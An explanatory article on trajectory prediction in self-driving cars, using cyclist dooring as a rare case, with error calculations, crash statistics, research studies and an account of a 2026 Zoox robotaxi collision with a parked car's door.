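# Prediction errors in rare traffic situations: self-driving cars, cyclists and opening car doors

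## How a self-driving car predicts movement, and what makes a case rare

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving of a car within set conditions, such as the streets of one city in ordinary weather, without needing a person ready to take over. Robotaxis use these systems. An ADS must estimate where everything around the car is and predict where each thing will go over the next few seconds. Predicting is harder because other road users may not yet have decided what to do.

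Most forecasts are easy because cars usually stay in their lanes, cyclists ride straight on, and parked cars stay parked. Prediction is harder in situations that are rare on the road or in the recordings developers use to train the software. A car door opening in front of a cyclist is a good example, partly because cyclists know the danger well but the recordings contain few examples of it.

### From sensor returns to the car's own path

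Suppose that a cyclist rides at 5 m/s (18 km/h) along the right-hand side of a street, with an ADS car some way behind her. In a system built from separate modules, she passes through the software in five steps:

1. Lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), radar and cameras send back points, echoes and pixels, some of which come from the cyclist.
2. Perception groups those returns into one object, classifies it as a cyclist and estimates its position, size, heading and speed.
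3. Tracking links the new detection to earlier ones, so that the cyclist keeps one identity and a history of movement. The result is a tracked state with margins of uncertainty, for instance 20 m ahead, give or take 0.2 m; parallel to the kerb, give or take 2 degrees; 5 m/s, give or take 0.3.
4. Trajectory prediction turns that state and history into several possible paths, with a probability for each.
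5. The planner, which chooses the car's own path and speed, compares those forecasts with the options open to the car.

In their survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) write that after the last handover, the planner rules out paths that could lead to a collision and selects a safe one from the rest. They give Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, as an example of the modular design, which has the advantage that engineers can test each component separately before joining them. They also caution that outsiders can hardly tell which algorithms a company actually uses on the road.

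### One predicted path or several

The simplest forecast assumes that the cyclist will keep her present speed and heading. At 5 m/s, it places her 5 × t metres further along a straight line after t seconds. This method needs no training data, and it is hard to improve on over half a second because a bicycle cannot change course much in that time. Over three seconds, it can be badly wrong. If a delivery van is standing in the bike lane 12 m ahead, for example, the predicted path runs straight through the van.

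A learned forecast comes from a neural network trained on recorded traffic. The network can use the van, the lane markings and the surrounding cars as well as the cyclist's movement. For the cyclist approaching the van, it might return three paths: she passes on the left with probability 0.6, brakes behind it with 0.3, or bumps onto the pavement with 0.1 (the numbers are invented). As Abdel Madjid and colleagues point out, the same past can lead to several futures, so the model has to output a distribution of paths. The planner needs the unlikely paths too, because one with a probability of 0.1 may be the only one in which the car runs her over.

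The network may underestimate the probability of a movement that was not in its training data, or leave it out altogether. Traffic rules help narrow the options, but only as far as people obey them. The survey lists speeding, crossing solid lines and running red lights among the behaviours a predictor must allow for. People also open car doors into moving traffic, even though this is an offence in California.

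### How a small error becomes a large one

A mistake in an early step does not stay there. Suppose that perception and tracking get everything about the cyclist right except her heading, which is off by 5 degrees. A constant-velocity forecast then drifts sideways by

speed × time × sin(5°) = 5 × 3 × 0.087 ≈ 1.3 m

after three seconds. After one second the error is only 0.44 m. For a rider at 8 m/s, a brisk pace on an electric bicycle, it reaches 2.1 m after three. A displacement of that size can put a rider who is keeping to her side of the road into the car's lane, and the car brakes for nothing. The opposite error is worse: the forecast keeps her at the kerb while she is in fact moving out.

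If a tracker calculated the cyclist's heading from just two positions half a second apart, during which the cyclist travels 2.5 m, a sideways error of 22 cm in one position would put the heading off by five degrees. Trackers therefore smooth over many readings, but a heavily smoothed estimate lags behind when the cyclist really does turn.

If the car misjudges a cyclist's speed by 0.5 m/s, its prediction will place her 1.5 m too far forward or back after three seconds. If the classifier labels her as a pedestrian, the car will predict the paths a pedestrian would probably take. And if the tracker loses her behind a van and then starts a new track, the car no longer has a record of her earlier movement, including any sign that she had begun to turn.

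Errors in perception and tracking can also affect a learned predictor, because its inputs come from the same systems. Research has often set this problem aside. Abdel Madjid and colleagues report that earlier reviews found, among other gaps, a shortage of pedestrian predictors that work from raw sensor data without assuming a perfect detector and tracker.

Some newer designs merge the steps. The survey describes Tesla's predictor as an end-to-end model that forecasts from camera sequences, and Aurora's, for trucks, as one that detects objects and forecasts their paths jointly. *UniUGP* (2025) goes further by combining scene understanding and path planning in a single model. Merging can avoid some handovers in which a module passes on only its best guess and discards the rest. It also makes failures harder to trace, because there may be no stored heading for an investigator to check. Some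 models now write out their reasoning, but *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) suggests that the written explanation is a poor guide to why the car steered as it did.

### Edge cases and the long tail

An edge case is a situation at or beyond the limits of what a particular system was designed, trained or tested for. The long tail is the very large collection of situations that are each rare but together make up a real share of the risk. People use the two terms almost interchangeably, but a rare situation is not always an edge case. For example, a cow on a city street is rare, but it is not an edge case for a car that brakes properly for any large obstacle.

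How rare a situation is depends on where one counts. The 2026 paper on reasoning models presents a dataset of one thousand scenarios, each 9 seconds long, and for part of its selection it measures rarity against an older and widely used dataset, nuScenes. It ranks kinds of situation from most to least frequent and treats whatever lies beyond the first 80 percent as long tail. Driving at night counts as long tail because 88 percent of the reference scenarios took place by day. Overtaking and changing lanes also fall in the tail. These situations are not rare on the road, but a model that learns from data is affected by how rare they are in that data.

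To build *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset of difficult situations, Waymo's researchers automatically searched a large stock of driving data and found that 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent, met their criteria. Reviewers then kept about 30 percent of those miles, or 0.03 percent of the original data. *UniUGP*, which uses the dataset, gives the figure as 0.003 percent, but the dataset paper's own arithmetic supports 0.03 percent. Night driving, at 12 percent, and Waymo's selection, at 0.03 percent, are both called "long tail" even though they differ by a factor of 400, so the term is hard to interpret without knowing the method of counting.

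### Dooring, and how often it happens

Dooring is a collision that someone causes by opening a vehicle door into the path of a cyclist or other road user. In *Safety Assistance Systems for Bicyclists*, Stratmann, Banh and colleagues (2024) describe a door opening just as a cyclist is about to pass close by, which leaves her too little time to brake and too little room to steer around it. Painted bike lanes right beside parked cars contribute to the problem, because the rider has to choose between staying within reach of the doors, leaving the lane, and keeping to its outer edge, where cars pass too close. The usual advice in Germany is to stay at least a metre away from stopped vehicles, a minimum that is smaller than the 1.3 m forecast error calculated above.

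The United States lacks good national figures on dooring, as Ken McLeod of the League of American Bicyclists noted in Claims Journal's *Separate Lanes, Laws Aren’t Enough to Stop Bicycle Dooring Incidents* (2017). Only one state was tracking doorings when WNYC examined figures for 2011 in *Data from Only State that Tracks Dooring Show Its Big Problem*. City counts are better, and San Francisco's cover the most years. Waymo's *Beyond the bike lane* cites the city's transport agency for 2012 to 2015. *Final Draft Crash Analysis* (Almdale and Sanders, 2023) covers 2017 to 2021, and *2023-2024 San Francisco Traffic Crashes Report* (Olea, 2025) covers 2020 to 2024.

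| City and period | Doorings recorded | Average per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2012–2015 | 203 | 51 | Waymo |
| San Francisco, 2017–2019 | 124 | 41 | Almdale and Sanders |
| San Francisco, 2020–2021 | 27 | 13.5 | Almdale and Sanders |
| San Francisco, 2020–2024 | 99 | 20 | Olea |
| Chicago, 2012 | 334 | 334 | Claims Journal |
| Chicago, 2014 | 203 | 203 | Claims Journal |
| Chicago, 2015 | 302 | 302 | Claims Journal |

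San Francisco's records show a fall in doorings after 2019, but it is hard to interpret because the pandemic also reduced cycling. The city's counters recorded roughly 40 percent fewer bicycle trips in the dry months of 2020 and 2021. Of the 124 doorings in 2017 to 2019, 11 killed or severely injured the cyclist. Olea puts dooring at about 11 percent of bicycle crashes, but the 99 doorings are 11 percent of only the 922 crashes in which the police thought the rider was probably not at fault. They are 4.6 percent of all 2,157 bicycle crashes in the period.

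Stratmann and colleagues report that in Berlin in 2021, offences while getting in or out of a vehicle were the third most common recorded cause of bicycle accidents for which another road user was responsible.

All these counts are probably too low. San Francisco's come from police reports, which miss some injuries and most crashes without injuries. The counts also leave out near misses, and there must be many of them. According to WNYC, observers in New York watched 11 locations for two days in 2010 and saw 77 dooring incidents, including near hits.

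In San Francisco, an opening car door injures a cyclist about once every 18 days, on the latest figures, and doors often open too close to riders. But a thousand 9-second clips add up to only two and a half hours of driving, and a random recording of that length would most likely contain no dooring.

### Three ways a door can matter to an automated car

A parked car's door may open into the path of the ADS car, even when no cyclist is present. The parked car, which the system can normally treat as a fixed block, suddenly becomes wider. Claims Journal reports that cyclists who worry about doors look through windows and at taillights for signs that someone is about to get out. An ADS could in principle use the same cues. It could also leave more room where the street is wide enough.

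In the next arrangement, the ADS car has stopped and its own passenger opens a door on a passing cyclist. Before the passenger pulls the handle, the system has to predict that a cyclist will approach from behind. In the Chicago data that WNYC examined, passengers opened the door in these crashes more often than drivers did. Michael Stephenson, a lawyer who represents cyclists, told Mission Local that many of his callers had been in accidents involving doors opened by ride-hail passengers. A robotaxi has no driver to warn the passenger. For ordinary cars, Stratmann and colleagues mention exit warnings from Audi and Mercedes, and doors from Hyundai and Ford that the car can block wholly or partly. Waymo says that it keeps refining where and how its cars stop, taking nearby bike lanes into account.

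Prediction is hardest when a cyclist hits another vehicle's open door, or swerves to avoid it, and ends up in the path of the ADS car. Human drivers face this situation too. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google is teaching its self-driving cars to share the road with cyclists* reports that in June 2016 the open door of a Jeep in Cambridge, Massachusetts, pushed a cyclist into the path of a landscaping truck, which killed her. Streetsblog NYC's *Cyclist Killed After Being Doored Into Traffic on Unsafe Brooklyn Street* (2024) reports a later death of the same kind. To predict such an event, a system has to connect the cyclist with the door, because the cyclist's own movement gives no sign of a swerve until it begins. Waymo's *Safely sharing road with cyclists* (2016) describes a car programmed to slow down or move over when it detects a parked car's open door near a cyclist, to give the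 rider room to go around. That rule covers doors that are already open, but the car has far less time to respond if a door opens when the rider is a few metres away.

### What the crash reports contain

Much of what the public knows about collisions of automated cars in the United States comes from reports under the Standing General Order (SGO), first issued in 2021 by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* sets out the current rules, in force since June 16, 2025. A company named in the order must report a crash if the automated driving system (ADS) was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it and someone was killed or taken to hospital, a vulnerable road user such as a cyclist was struck, an airbag deployed, a vehicle was towed, or property damage exceeded a threshold. Companies must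 report the most severe crashes within five days and the others monthly. Each report gives the company, the vehicle, the month, the road conditions, what the car collided with, and a description of what happened.

A crash report does not establish fault. Companies must file one even if they have not verified the information or do not agree with it. They must pass on new facts they receive, but they do not have to look for them. They also do not have to state how many cars they run or how far those cars drive, so the reports can be used to count crashes but not to calculate crash rates. The same crash can also appear more than once.

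Early crash data on cyclists was sparse. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) counted 130 crashes of ADS-equipped vehicles in roughly the first ten months of reporting. Of these, 11 involved vulnerable road users, 7 of whom were cyclists. The report classified crashes by the vehicle's equipment, so the ADS was not necessarily driving at the moment of impact.

The narrative matters most in door cases because it is usually the only field that records the order of events, such as who opened which door and when the cyclist began to swerve. It is also one of three fields that companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects to this, arguing that researchers need the narrative to understand how a crash happened, though it accepts that real trade secrets may deserve protection. NHTSA's order covers only crashes,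 so the files will not include a cyclist who swerves around a stranger's door and just misses a robotaxi.

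## A cyclist swerves around an opening door: the scenario in numbers

This scenario is invented and uses round figures for an ordinary city street. An ADS car drives at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) past a row of parked cars on its right. It is about to overtake a cyclist who is riding in the same direction at 5 m/s, close to the parked cars. When she is 8 m from one of the parked cars, somebody inside it opens a door. She takes 0.6 s to react and then steers left into the ADS car's lane, accelerating sideways at 2 m/s².

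Suppose that the ADS uses the simplest forecast, which extends the cyclist's present speed and heading in a straight line.

| Time after the door opens | Cyclist | Forecast for the next 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8 m before the door, riding straight | Stays out of the car's lane |
| 0.6 s | 5 m before the door, starting to swerve | Stays out of the car's lane |
| 0.8 s | 4 cm further left, heading changed by 5 degrees | Drifts 0.8 m to the left |
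| 1.1 s | 25 cm further left, heading changed by 11 degrees | Drifts 2 m to the left, into the car's lane |
| 1.6 s | Beside the door, 1 m further left | Already in the car's lane |

Until the cyclist starts to swerve, the cyclist's predicted path does not conflict with the ADS car. That path is also physically impossible, because it goes straight through the open door.

The start of the swerve is hard to recognise. After 0.2 s of swerving, the cyclist's heading has changed by only about 5 degrees, which a tracker could smooth away as measurement error. The ADS therefore needs time to recognise the swerve, and more time to choose a response and apply the brakes. The calculation below uses total delays of 0.5 s and 1 s.

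### How much room the car needs

To avoid hitting a cyclist who keeps riding, the ADS car only has to slow to her speed before it reaches her back wheel. The relevant speed is therefore the closing speed, the difference between the car's speed and hers, which is v = 11.2 − 5 = 6.2 m/s.

During the delay, d, the gap shrinks by v × d. The car then brakes with deceleration a, and the closing speed falls evenly to zero. This takes v/a seconds at an average closing speed of v/2, so the gap shrinks by a further v²/(2a). The gap needed at the start of the swerve is therefore

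gap = v × d + v² / (2a)

With firm braking of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 s, the stopping distance is 6.3 m, made up of 3.1 m during the delay and 3.2 m while braking. With a delay of 1 s, the stopping distance is 9.4 m.

If the cyclist hits the door, falls and comes to rest at once in the lane, the car has to stop completely. The closing speed is then the car's full speed of 11.2 m/s.

| What happens | Car's speed | Gap needed, 0.5 s delay | Gap needed, 1 s delay |
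|---|---|---|---|
| She swerves and keeps riding | 11.2 m/s | 6.3 m | 9.4 m |
| She falls and stops at once | 11.2 m/s | 16 m | 22 m |
| She swerves and keeps riding | 8 m/s | 2.3 m | 3.8 m |
| She falls and stops at once | 8 m/s | 9.3 m | 13.3 m |

If the car slows from 11.2 to 8 m/s before anything happens, the gap needed for the swerve shrinks by nearly two thirds, even though the car's speed falls by less than a third. The cyclist's speed stays the same, so the closing speed also falls by 3.2 m/s, which halves it.

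A gap of 9.4 m is enough if the cyclist swerves, whether the car starts braking after 0.5 s or 1 s. If she falls instead, a car travelling at 11.2 m/s hits her at about 8.9 m/s (20 mph) with a 0.5 s delay, and with a 1 s delay it reaches her before it starts braking. A car that had already slowed to 8 m/s and starts braking after 0.5 s stops just short of her.

In a similar example from *Starting Movement Detection of Cyclists Using Smart Devices* (2018), an automated car travelling at 50 km/h starts braking at 8 m/s² when it is 15 m from a crossing cyclist, and stops 3 m short. The calculation is correct but leaves out any delay before braking. At that speed, a delay of little more than 0.2 s would use up the remaining 3 m.

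### What the calculation leaves out

Brakes take time to reach full force. If the deceleration builds up evenly over 0.3 s, the effect is about the same as adding 0.15 s to the delay, which uses up another 0.9 m in the swerve case. A wet road also lengthens the braking distance.

The cyclist may also brake as she swerves. If she slows to 3 m/s, the closing speed rises to 8.2 m/s and the gap needed with a 0.5 s delay rises from 6.3 to 9.7 m. But a rider who falls usually slides or rolls forward, and every metre she travels this way gives the car another metre to stop in.

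The formula also puts the cyclist in the car's path from the moment she starts to swerve, although she needs about a second to move over. The result is therefore cautious for a car well behind her. This margin does not help if the car is already alongside. Braking may then come too late, and her safety depends on the space the car left when it began to overtake. Steering away can also help if the next lane is empty.

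Falls like the one in the table are a known danger. CalBike, a Californian cycling organisation, warns that merely clipping a door with the handlebar can throw a rider into traffic. Waymo's *Sharing The Road to a Safer Future* mentions riders who fall or fly off their bicycles and says the company has designed its system to react safely, but gives no figures. Waymo also describes a real case in Arizona in which a cyclist fell in front of one of its cars. A human specialist took over, and the company says a later simulation confirmed that the system would have responded safely by itself. The description omits the speed and distance, so outsiders cannot compare the case with the 16 m in the table.

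### Why the parked car matters more than the cyclist

The door of the parked car is the best evidence about the cyclist's next move. A longer recording of her path or a more precise estimate of her speed would not make the swerve predictable, because the opening door causes it.

Suppose the ADS brakes in response to the door opening, which happens 0.6 s before the cyclist starts to swerve. With the same 0.5 s delay, the brakes come on 0.1 s before the swerve. When she starts to swerve, the closing speed has dropped to 5.6 m/s, and the car needs a gap of only 2.6 m instead of 6.3 m.

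This only works if the sensors detect the door as soon as it starts to open, and if the software accounts for the possibility that the door may make the cyclist swerve. A system could detect the door correctly, classify it as an obstacle outside the car's lane and still predict that the cyclist will ride straight on.

Waymo (2019) describes a similar forecast, in which a car predicts that a cyclist will leave the bike lane to get around a parked trailer. This movement is easier to predict than a swerve around an opening door, because the trailer is there long before the cyclist reaches it.

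### Signs that a door is about to open

An ADS can gain more time by predicting the door as well. Several things could help it:

- somebody is sitting in the parked car;
- the car parked only moments ago, so its driver will probably get out soon;
- its brake lights have just gone off, or a light has come on inside;
- the door is slightly ajar.

An ADS may have an advantage with a car that has just parked, if its tracker recorded the car pulling in and kept the record. A human driver arriving later would see only another stationary car.

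*Method And Apparatus For Taking An Action Based Upon Movement*, a patent application, proposes detecting a sequence of events at a stationary vehicle that indicates its door will open. It also covers signs that a parked vehicle will pull out into the lane. These two outcomes may be hard to tell apart in advance, since an occupied car with its lights on could do either. The difference may not matter much to the cyclist, because both would give her a reason to move left.

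The signs are often missing, and CalBike advises riders not to count on them, since people in parked cars can be hard to see and may open a door suddenly. Headrests, tinted glass and other parked cars can block the view. Stratmann and colleagues are working on a system in which cars and bicycles exchange radio messages, so that a warning could reach road users who cannot see the door. They have built a door scenario into a simulator with a real bicycle on a training stand. Radio messages would help an ADS only if the parked car was equipped to send them.

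A driver looking over the shoulder is another possible sign that a door is about to open, but the drivers who pose the most danger may not look. *Cyclists and open vehicle doors* examined recordings of ordinary bicycle rides and found 13 events involving doors, or 0.59 per trip, which implies about 22 trips. Most of the drivers did not look towards the cyclist before opening the door. In every case the cyclist avoided a collision by taking evasive action.

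That study is small, but it suggests that riders commonly take evasive action when a door opens close to them. It does not give the probability of a swerve, partly because riders can also brake, and partly because a door that troubled nobody may not have been counted as an event. The same study found that doors accounted for 8.4 percent of 1,247 bicycle crashes in police records and 3.1 percent of 401 in hospital records. A developer who studied only crashes would miss the far more frequent cases in which the rider gets out of the way and ends up in front of a following car.

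### Signs from the cyclist, and studies of cyclist prediction

The cyclist may also give signs, such as looking over her shoulder, leaning or stretching out an arm. Waymo's *Safely sharing the road with cyclists* (2016) describes software that detects hand signals and remembers them, because riders often signal well before they turn. A cyclist who has noticed somebody in a parked car might look back and signal before moving out, but one who is surprised by a door has no time to do so.

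Researchers have measured how early a camera can detect a change in a cyclist's movement. Older work concentrated on cyclists starting from rest. Zernetsch, Kress and colleagues (2018), in *Early Start Intention Detection of Cyclists Using Motion History Images*, used 394 recorded starts at a junction in Germany. Their method overlaid the cyclist's outlines from successive video frames, with older outlines darker, so a single image showed the recent movement. A neural network then classified the cyclist as waiting or moving.

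The network reached an F1 score of 100 percent, with no missed starts or false alarms, on average 0.144 s after the front or back wheel first moved. An older method with a simpler classifier took 0.506 s to reach its best score of just under 98 percent. At the closing speed in the door scenario, the gap shrinks by 2.2 m during that extra 0.36 s.

The perfect score comes from a test set of about 79 starts, a fifth of the data. Even with no errors in 79 attempts, the true error rate could be almost 4 percent. The cameras were also fixed above the junction, and the researchers marked the position of each cyclist's head by hand.

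Earlier work by the same group helps explain why such early detection is possible. The cyclists' heads moved on average 0.33 s before their bicycles did, and 29 percent of the riders began with an arm movement. People getting ready to set off have to shift their weight and find the pedal. These studies did not include sudden swerves, so it is uncertain whether similar movements precede them.

*Starting Movement Detection of Cyclists Using Smart Devices* used the motion sensors in a device the cyclist wore. The device could signal to an approaching car that the cyclist had started moving, even when a bus hid them from view. In the door scenario, however, it would signal the swerve only once the cyclist's body had begun to move.

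Zernetsch, Reichert and colleagues (2021), in *Cyclist Intention Detection*, extended the work from detecting starts to forecasting paths. They recorded 1,648 scenes at the same kind of fixed installation, 672 of them with cyclists who followed instructions and 976 with ordinary passers-by. The system worked in three steps:

1. It used the cyclist's outline and head positions over the past second to estimate the probabilities of six states: waiting, starting, moving, stopping, turning left and turning right.
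2. A separate model for each state forecast the cyclist's position up to 2.5 s ahead, as a most likely point with a surrounding region of uncertainty.
3. The system combined the forecasts, giving each one a weight equal to the probability of its state.

The combination produced narrower regions than a single model for all movements, and its stated probabilities more closely matched how often cyclists ended up inside them. The predicted positions were about equally accurate. Narrow regions matter because a region that covers the whole street will nearly always contain the cyclist, but the planner cannot use it to find a way past her.

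None of the six states represents a swerve, so the system would have to treat a swerve as the start of a left turn. It would have to detect this from the cyclist's movement, because the door is not among its inputs.

Newer work takes some account of the cyclist's surroundings. *Great GATsBi* (2025) argues that bicycles are especially hard to predict because they have the dynamics of a vehicle but are almost as manoeuvrable as a pedestrian, and that earlier models mostly treated them like pedestrians. It combines a physical model of the bicycle with a model of how road users react to one another. Its inputs are the past paths of the cyclist and nearby road users, and a parked car has no meaningful path, even while its door is opening.

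*Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (2026) approaches the problem from the car's side. Reachability analysis calculates the situations in which a car could still avoid a collision, given what the other road user might do. The gap formula above is a much simpler calculation of this kind, with one dimension and one assumed movement. Reinforcement learning, the other part of the method, trains software by trial and error.

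The paper uses data from 34 million miles of driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan, by about 2,800 vehicles fitted with sensors. Before filtering, the data contained around 40,500 encounters with cyclists, or one for every 840 miles. The filter removed encounters shorter than a second and, according to the paper's description, those with a cyclist on the right-hand side of the road, which is where a cyclist passing kerbside parked cars in the United States would normally be. Even a very large driving dataset can therefore contain little about cyclists swerving around opening doors after researchers filter it for another purpose.

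### Adding the door to the forecast

A forecast can include the door by considering separately what the cyclist will do if it opens and what she will do if it stays shut:

P(swerve) = P(door opens) × P(swerve if it opens) + P(door stays shut) × P(swerve if it stays shut)

Suppose the cyclist has an 80 percent chance of swerving if the door opens and a 0.2 percent chance if it doesn't, for example because of a pothole. Suppose also that one parked car in a thousand has a door that opens at the wrong moment. These numbers, like all those in the table below, are invented.

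| What the ADS has detected | Probability that the door opens | Probability of a swerve |
|---|---|---|
| A parked car, nothing else | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Somebody sitting in it | 1% | 1% |
| Somebody sitting in it, and it has just parked | 9% | 7% |
| The door opening | 100% | 80% |

A car whose door is about to be opened from the inside always has somebody in it. If only one in ten of the other parked cars does, detecting an occupant multiplies the odds of an opening door by ten, as in the second row. The third row assumes that, among occupied cars, having just parked multiplies the odds by another ten. This factor is restricted to occupied cars because cars that have just parked nearly always contain people, so a system that treated the two signs as independent would count part of the same evidence twice.

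A clear view of empty seats, on the other hand, lowers the probability of a door opening from the inside almost to zero, and the ADS then has less reason to slow down. If the ADS cannot see the seats, for example because the windows are tinted, the probability should stay the same. Treating "no occupant detected" as "no occupant" would be a serious mistake in that case.

A system that tracks only the cyclist would predict about a 0.3 percent chance of a swerve in all four rows until she begins to move sideways. That figure might be quite accurate as an average over a whole city, but it is wrong for the parked car she is about to pass.

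A neural network could learn these connections from recordings if they contained enough examples of doors opening near cyclists, but they probably do not. Engineers can instead add the connection as a rule, as Waymo did for doors that are already open, or estimate the probability of the door opening separately and pass it to the model that forecasts the cyclist's path.

A patent application from Uber, *Control System To Adjust Operation Of An Autonomous Vehicle* (Pilarski, Bagnell and colleagues, 2017), describes a system that calculates the probability that a road user will interfere with the car's path, including a cyclist who is not yet on course to do so. The system takes parked cars into account, since a fast cyclist at the side of the street may pose less risk where few cars are parked. The application describes what the engineers proposed and is not evidence of how Uber's cars behaved.

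The proposal also adjusts the probabilities to local habits. In a district with many bicycle messengers, the system could treat a fast bicycle close to the car as less of a threat than it would elsewhere. That may be reasonable when a messenger is weaving through traffic on purpose, but it would work poorly when a car door opens, because a door can surprise an experienced rider as easily as anyone else.

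### Planning for a swerve with a probability of 1 percent

In the second row of the table, the cyclist has a 99 percent chance of riding straight on. A planner that considered only the most likely path would overtake at full speed, nearly always without causing harm. If it instead treated every possible path as certain, it would hardly ever overtake a cyclist. A better approach is to multiply the harm from each path by its probability, add the results, and compare the total with the drawbacks of avoiding that harm.

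Suppose that the ADS car slows gently from 11.2 to 8 m/s, holds that speed for 30 m and then speeds up again at the same gentle rate of 1.5 m/s². This costs about 1.7 s. Suppose too that a swerve would lead to a collision at the higher speed but not at the lower one. With a 1 percent probability of a swerve, slowing down is worthwhile if preventing the collision is worth more than

1.7 s / 0.01 = 170 s

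of delay, or just under three minutes. Hardly anybody would refuse to arrive three minutes late to avoid running over a cyclist. If only one swerve in ten would have ended in a collision, because the car is usually further back or leaves enough room, the figure rises to about half an hour, and slowing down is still clearly right.

The injuries can be severe even without a second vehicle. VicRoads' *Car doors & bike riders* counts 726 doorings of cyclists in Victoria, Australia, from July 2014 to June 2019, 207 of which caused serious injuries and one of which was fatal. Surprise may make a collision with a moving car worse. Waymo's *Protecting Vulnerable Road Users* describes a reconstruction of 335 collisions between human-driven vehicles and pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. Surprising behaviour and limited visibility were both associated with differences in collision speed and estimated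 injury risk.

Pilarski and colleagues apply the same reasoning through a threshold. The car takes precautions once the probability of interference exceeds this threshold, which can depend on how much harm a collision would do. The precautions include slowing down, moving away from the bike lane and even drifting over the centre line. The car takes them before any cyclist is in its way, so it has more time to respond if one falls into its path.

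*Prediction-Based Reachability Analysis for Collision Risk Assessment on Highways* (2022) describes a simulated motorway scenario in which another car starts to change lanes at 1 s and cuts in front of the automated one. With a method that predicts the manoeuvre, the estimated probability of a collision is 2 percent at 2 s and 20.7 percent at 2.4 s. A planner with a 2 percent threshold would therefore respond 0.4 s earlier than one with a 20 percent threshold, which corresponds to 2.5 m in the door scenario.

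The paper compares its method with an existing one that failed to predict the manoeuvre and still gave a probability of zero at 2 s. Across 33 simulated crashes, the new method's probability passed 20 percent an average of 0.76 s earlier than the existing method's. But both methods were applied to a car that had already begun to change lanes, whereas in the door scenario the useful warning comes before the cyclist has changed speed or direction.

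### The cost of slowing for every parked car

For a parked car with no other signs, the probability is 0.3 percent, and the three minutes calculated above become less than ten, which is still a small delay. But a street can have hundreds of parked cars. If the self-driving car slows down for all of them, driving 3 km at 8 m/s instead of 11.2 m/s adds 107 s, or 40 percent, to the journey.

Braking can lead to collisions as well as delays. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, reported to NHTSA a collision in Las Vegas in April 2024. According to Zoox, one of its test cars braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit the car from behind. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes three real or simulated events in which a pedestrian or cyclist ran into a Waymo car at low speed. In each case, the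 car had just slowed and stopped, possibly in a way the other person did not expect.

These events are a reason to avoid sudden braking, but not to avoid caution. Slowing by 3.2 m/s at 1.5 m/s² takes about two seconds and gives the traffic behind time to respond. The ADS car can also be cautious only where it helps. If no cyclist is nearby, it doesn't need to allow for a swerve, although somebody may still step out of the parked car. If there is a cyclist, the ADS car can wait behind her until it has room to pass in the next lane.

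Some cases will remain in which no reasonable speed is low enough. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) examined a related problem in simulation, in which an automated car limited its speed according to what might be hidden from its sensors. The paper concluded that the resulting behaviour was not suitable for safe automated driving. It also argued that developers alone should not decide in which dangerous situations a car may fail to avoid a collision, because that means deciding how much risk other people must accept.

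In the door scenario, this choice consists of a few numbers, such as how fast the car overtakes a cyclist beside an occupied parked car and how much space it leaves. Companies could publish both without revealing how their software works.

### Has it happened?

Human drivers have hit cyclists whom another car's door forced into their path, as in the death in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that The Christian Science Monitor reported. Web searches turn up no report of an automated car hitting a cyclist this way, though NHTSA's complete files may contain one. In a comparable case in San Francisco in 2023, another car threw a pedestrian in front of a Cruise robotaxi, but no door or bicycle was involved.

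Several crash reports filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order and republished on the website Platform Aeronaut share some elements of this scenario. *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) concerns a cyclist who needed hospital treatment in San Francisco, but the door belonged to the Waymo car. *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) describes a collision in the same city in March 2026. A Waymo car was waiting at a red light when its passenger opened the rear right door, and a cyclist coming up the bike lane from behind hit the door and fell.

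Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) describes a collision in Los Angeles that January. A passenger car had stopped at the kerb, and as a Waymo car passed it on the right, somebody inside the stopped car opened the front right door into the Waymo car's front left side. No cyclist was involved.

The crash in this scenario would probably count as a dooring in San Francisco's statistics. The San Francisco Police Department's *Traffic Collisions/Incidents Involving Bicycles* instructs officers to record a collision even if the cyclist avoids the door but overturns or hits another vehicle. The city recorded about 20 doorings a year from 2020 to 2024. If one in ten pushed a cyclist into a moving car, and one in twenty of those cars was a robotaxi, such a crash would happen about once in ten years. The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that robotaxis handle the situation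 well.

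## Robotaxis and the doors of parked cars: the Zoox collision of January 2026

A collision with a car door can also injure the person holding the door. On Saturday, January 17, 2026, at about 1:30 p.m., a Zoox robotaxi driving along 15th Street in San Francisco, near Mission Street, hit the driver's door of a parked 1977 Cadillac Coupe DeVille. The impact injured the hand of the car's owner, Jamel Durden, who patrols the neighbourhood as a street ambassador for a group called Ahsing Solutions. Zoox had begun offering rides in the city two months earlier.

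Mission Local (2026) published photographs of both vehicles. The Cadillac had a dented door and a smashed window. The robotaxi had cracked glass in its sliding side doors and a long scrape along the bottom. This damage suggests that the Cadillac's door caught the robotaxi's side rather than its front, but it does not show whether the robotaxi was already alongside when the door opened, or whether it had begun to steer away.

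### Was the door opening or closing?

Durden declined to answer questions, but his manager, Terraine Miller, relayed his account. According to Mission Local, Durden was ending his break and trying to open the door to get out. But according to SFist (2026), Miller told the San Francisco Chronicle that Durden had his hand on the door and was shutting it when the robotaxi hit it.

Zoox says that the driver of a parked vehicle "suddenly opened their door" into the robotaxi's path, and that the robotaxi detected the door and tried to avoid it but could not. The company also says the robotaxi did not strike Durden himself. That is compatible with his injury, since a door can crush a hand without the other vehicle touching the hand.

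Whether the door was opening or closing matters because it affects how much warning the robotaxi had. Neither side has given the robotaxi's speed. If it was travelling at 25 mph, it would have needed 16 m to stop with a delay of 0.5 s and firm braking, as in the scenario with the fallen cyclist. If the door had opened three seconds before the impact, the robotaxi would have been about 34 m away, roughly twice its stopping distance. If the door had opened one second before the impact, the robotaxi would have been about 11 m away and could not have stopped in time.

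Both versions may also be true. Durden could have opened the door suddenly, as Zoox said, then seen the robotaxi and been closing the door at the moment of impact.

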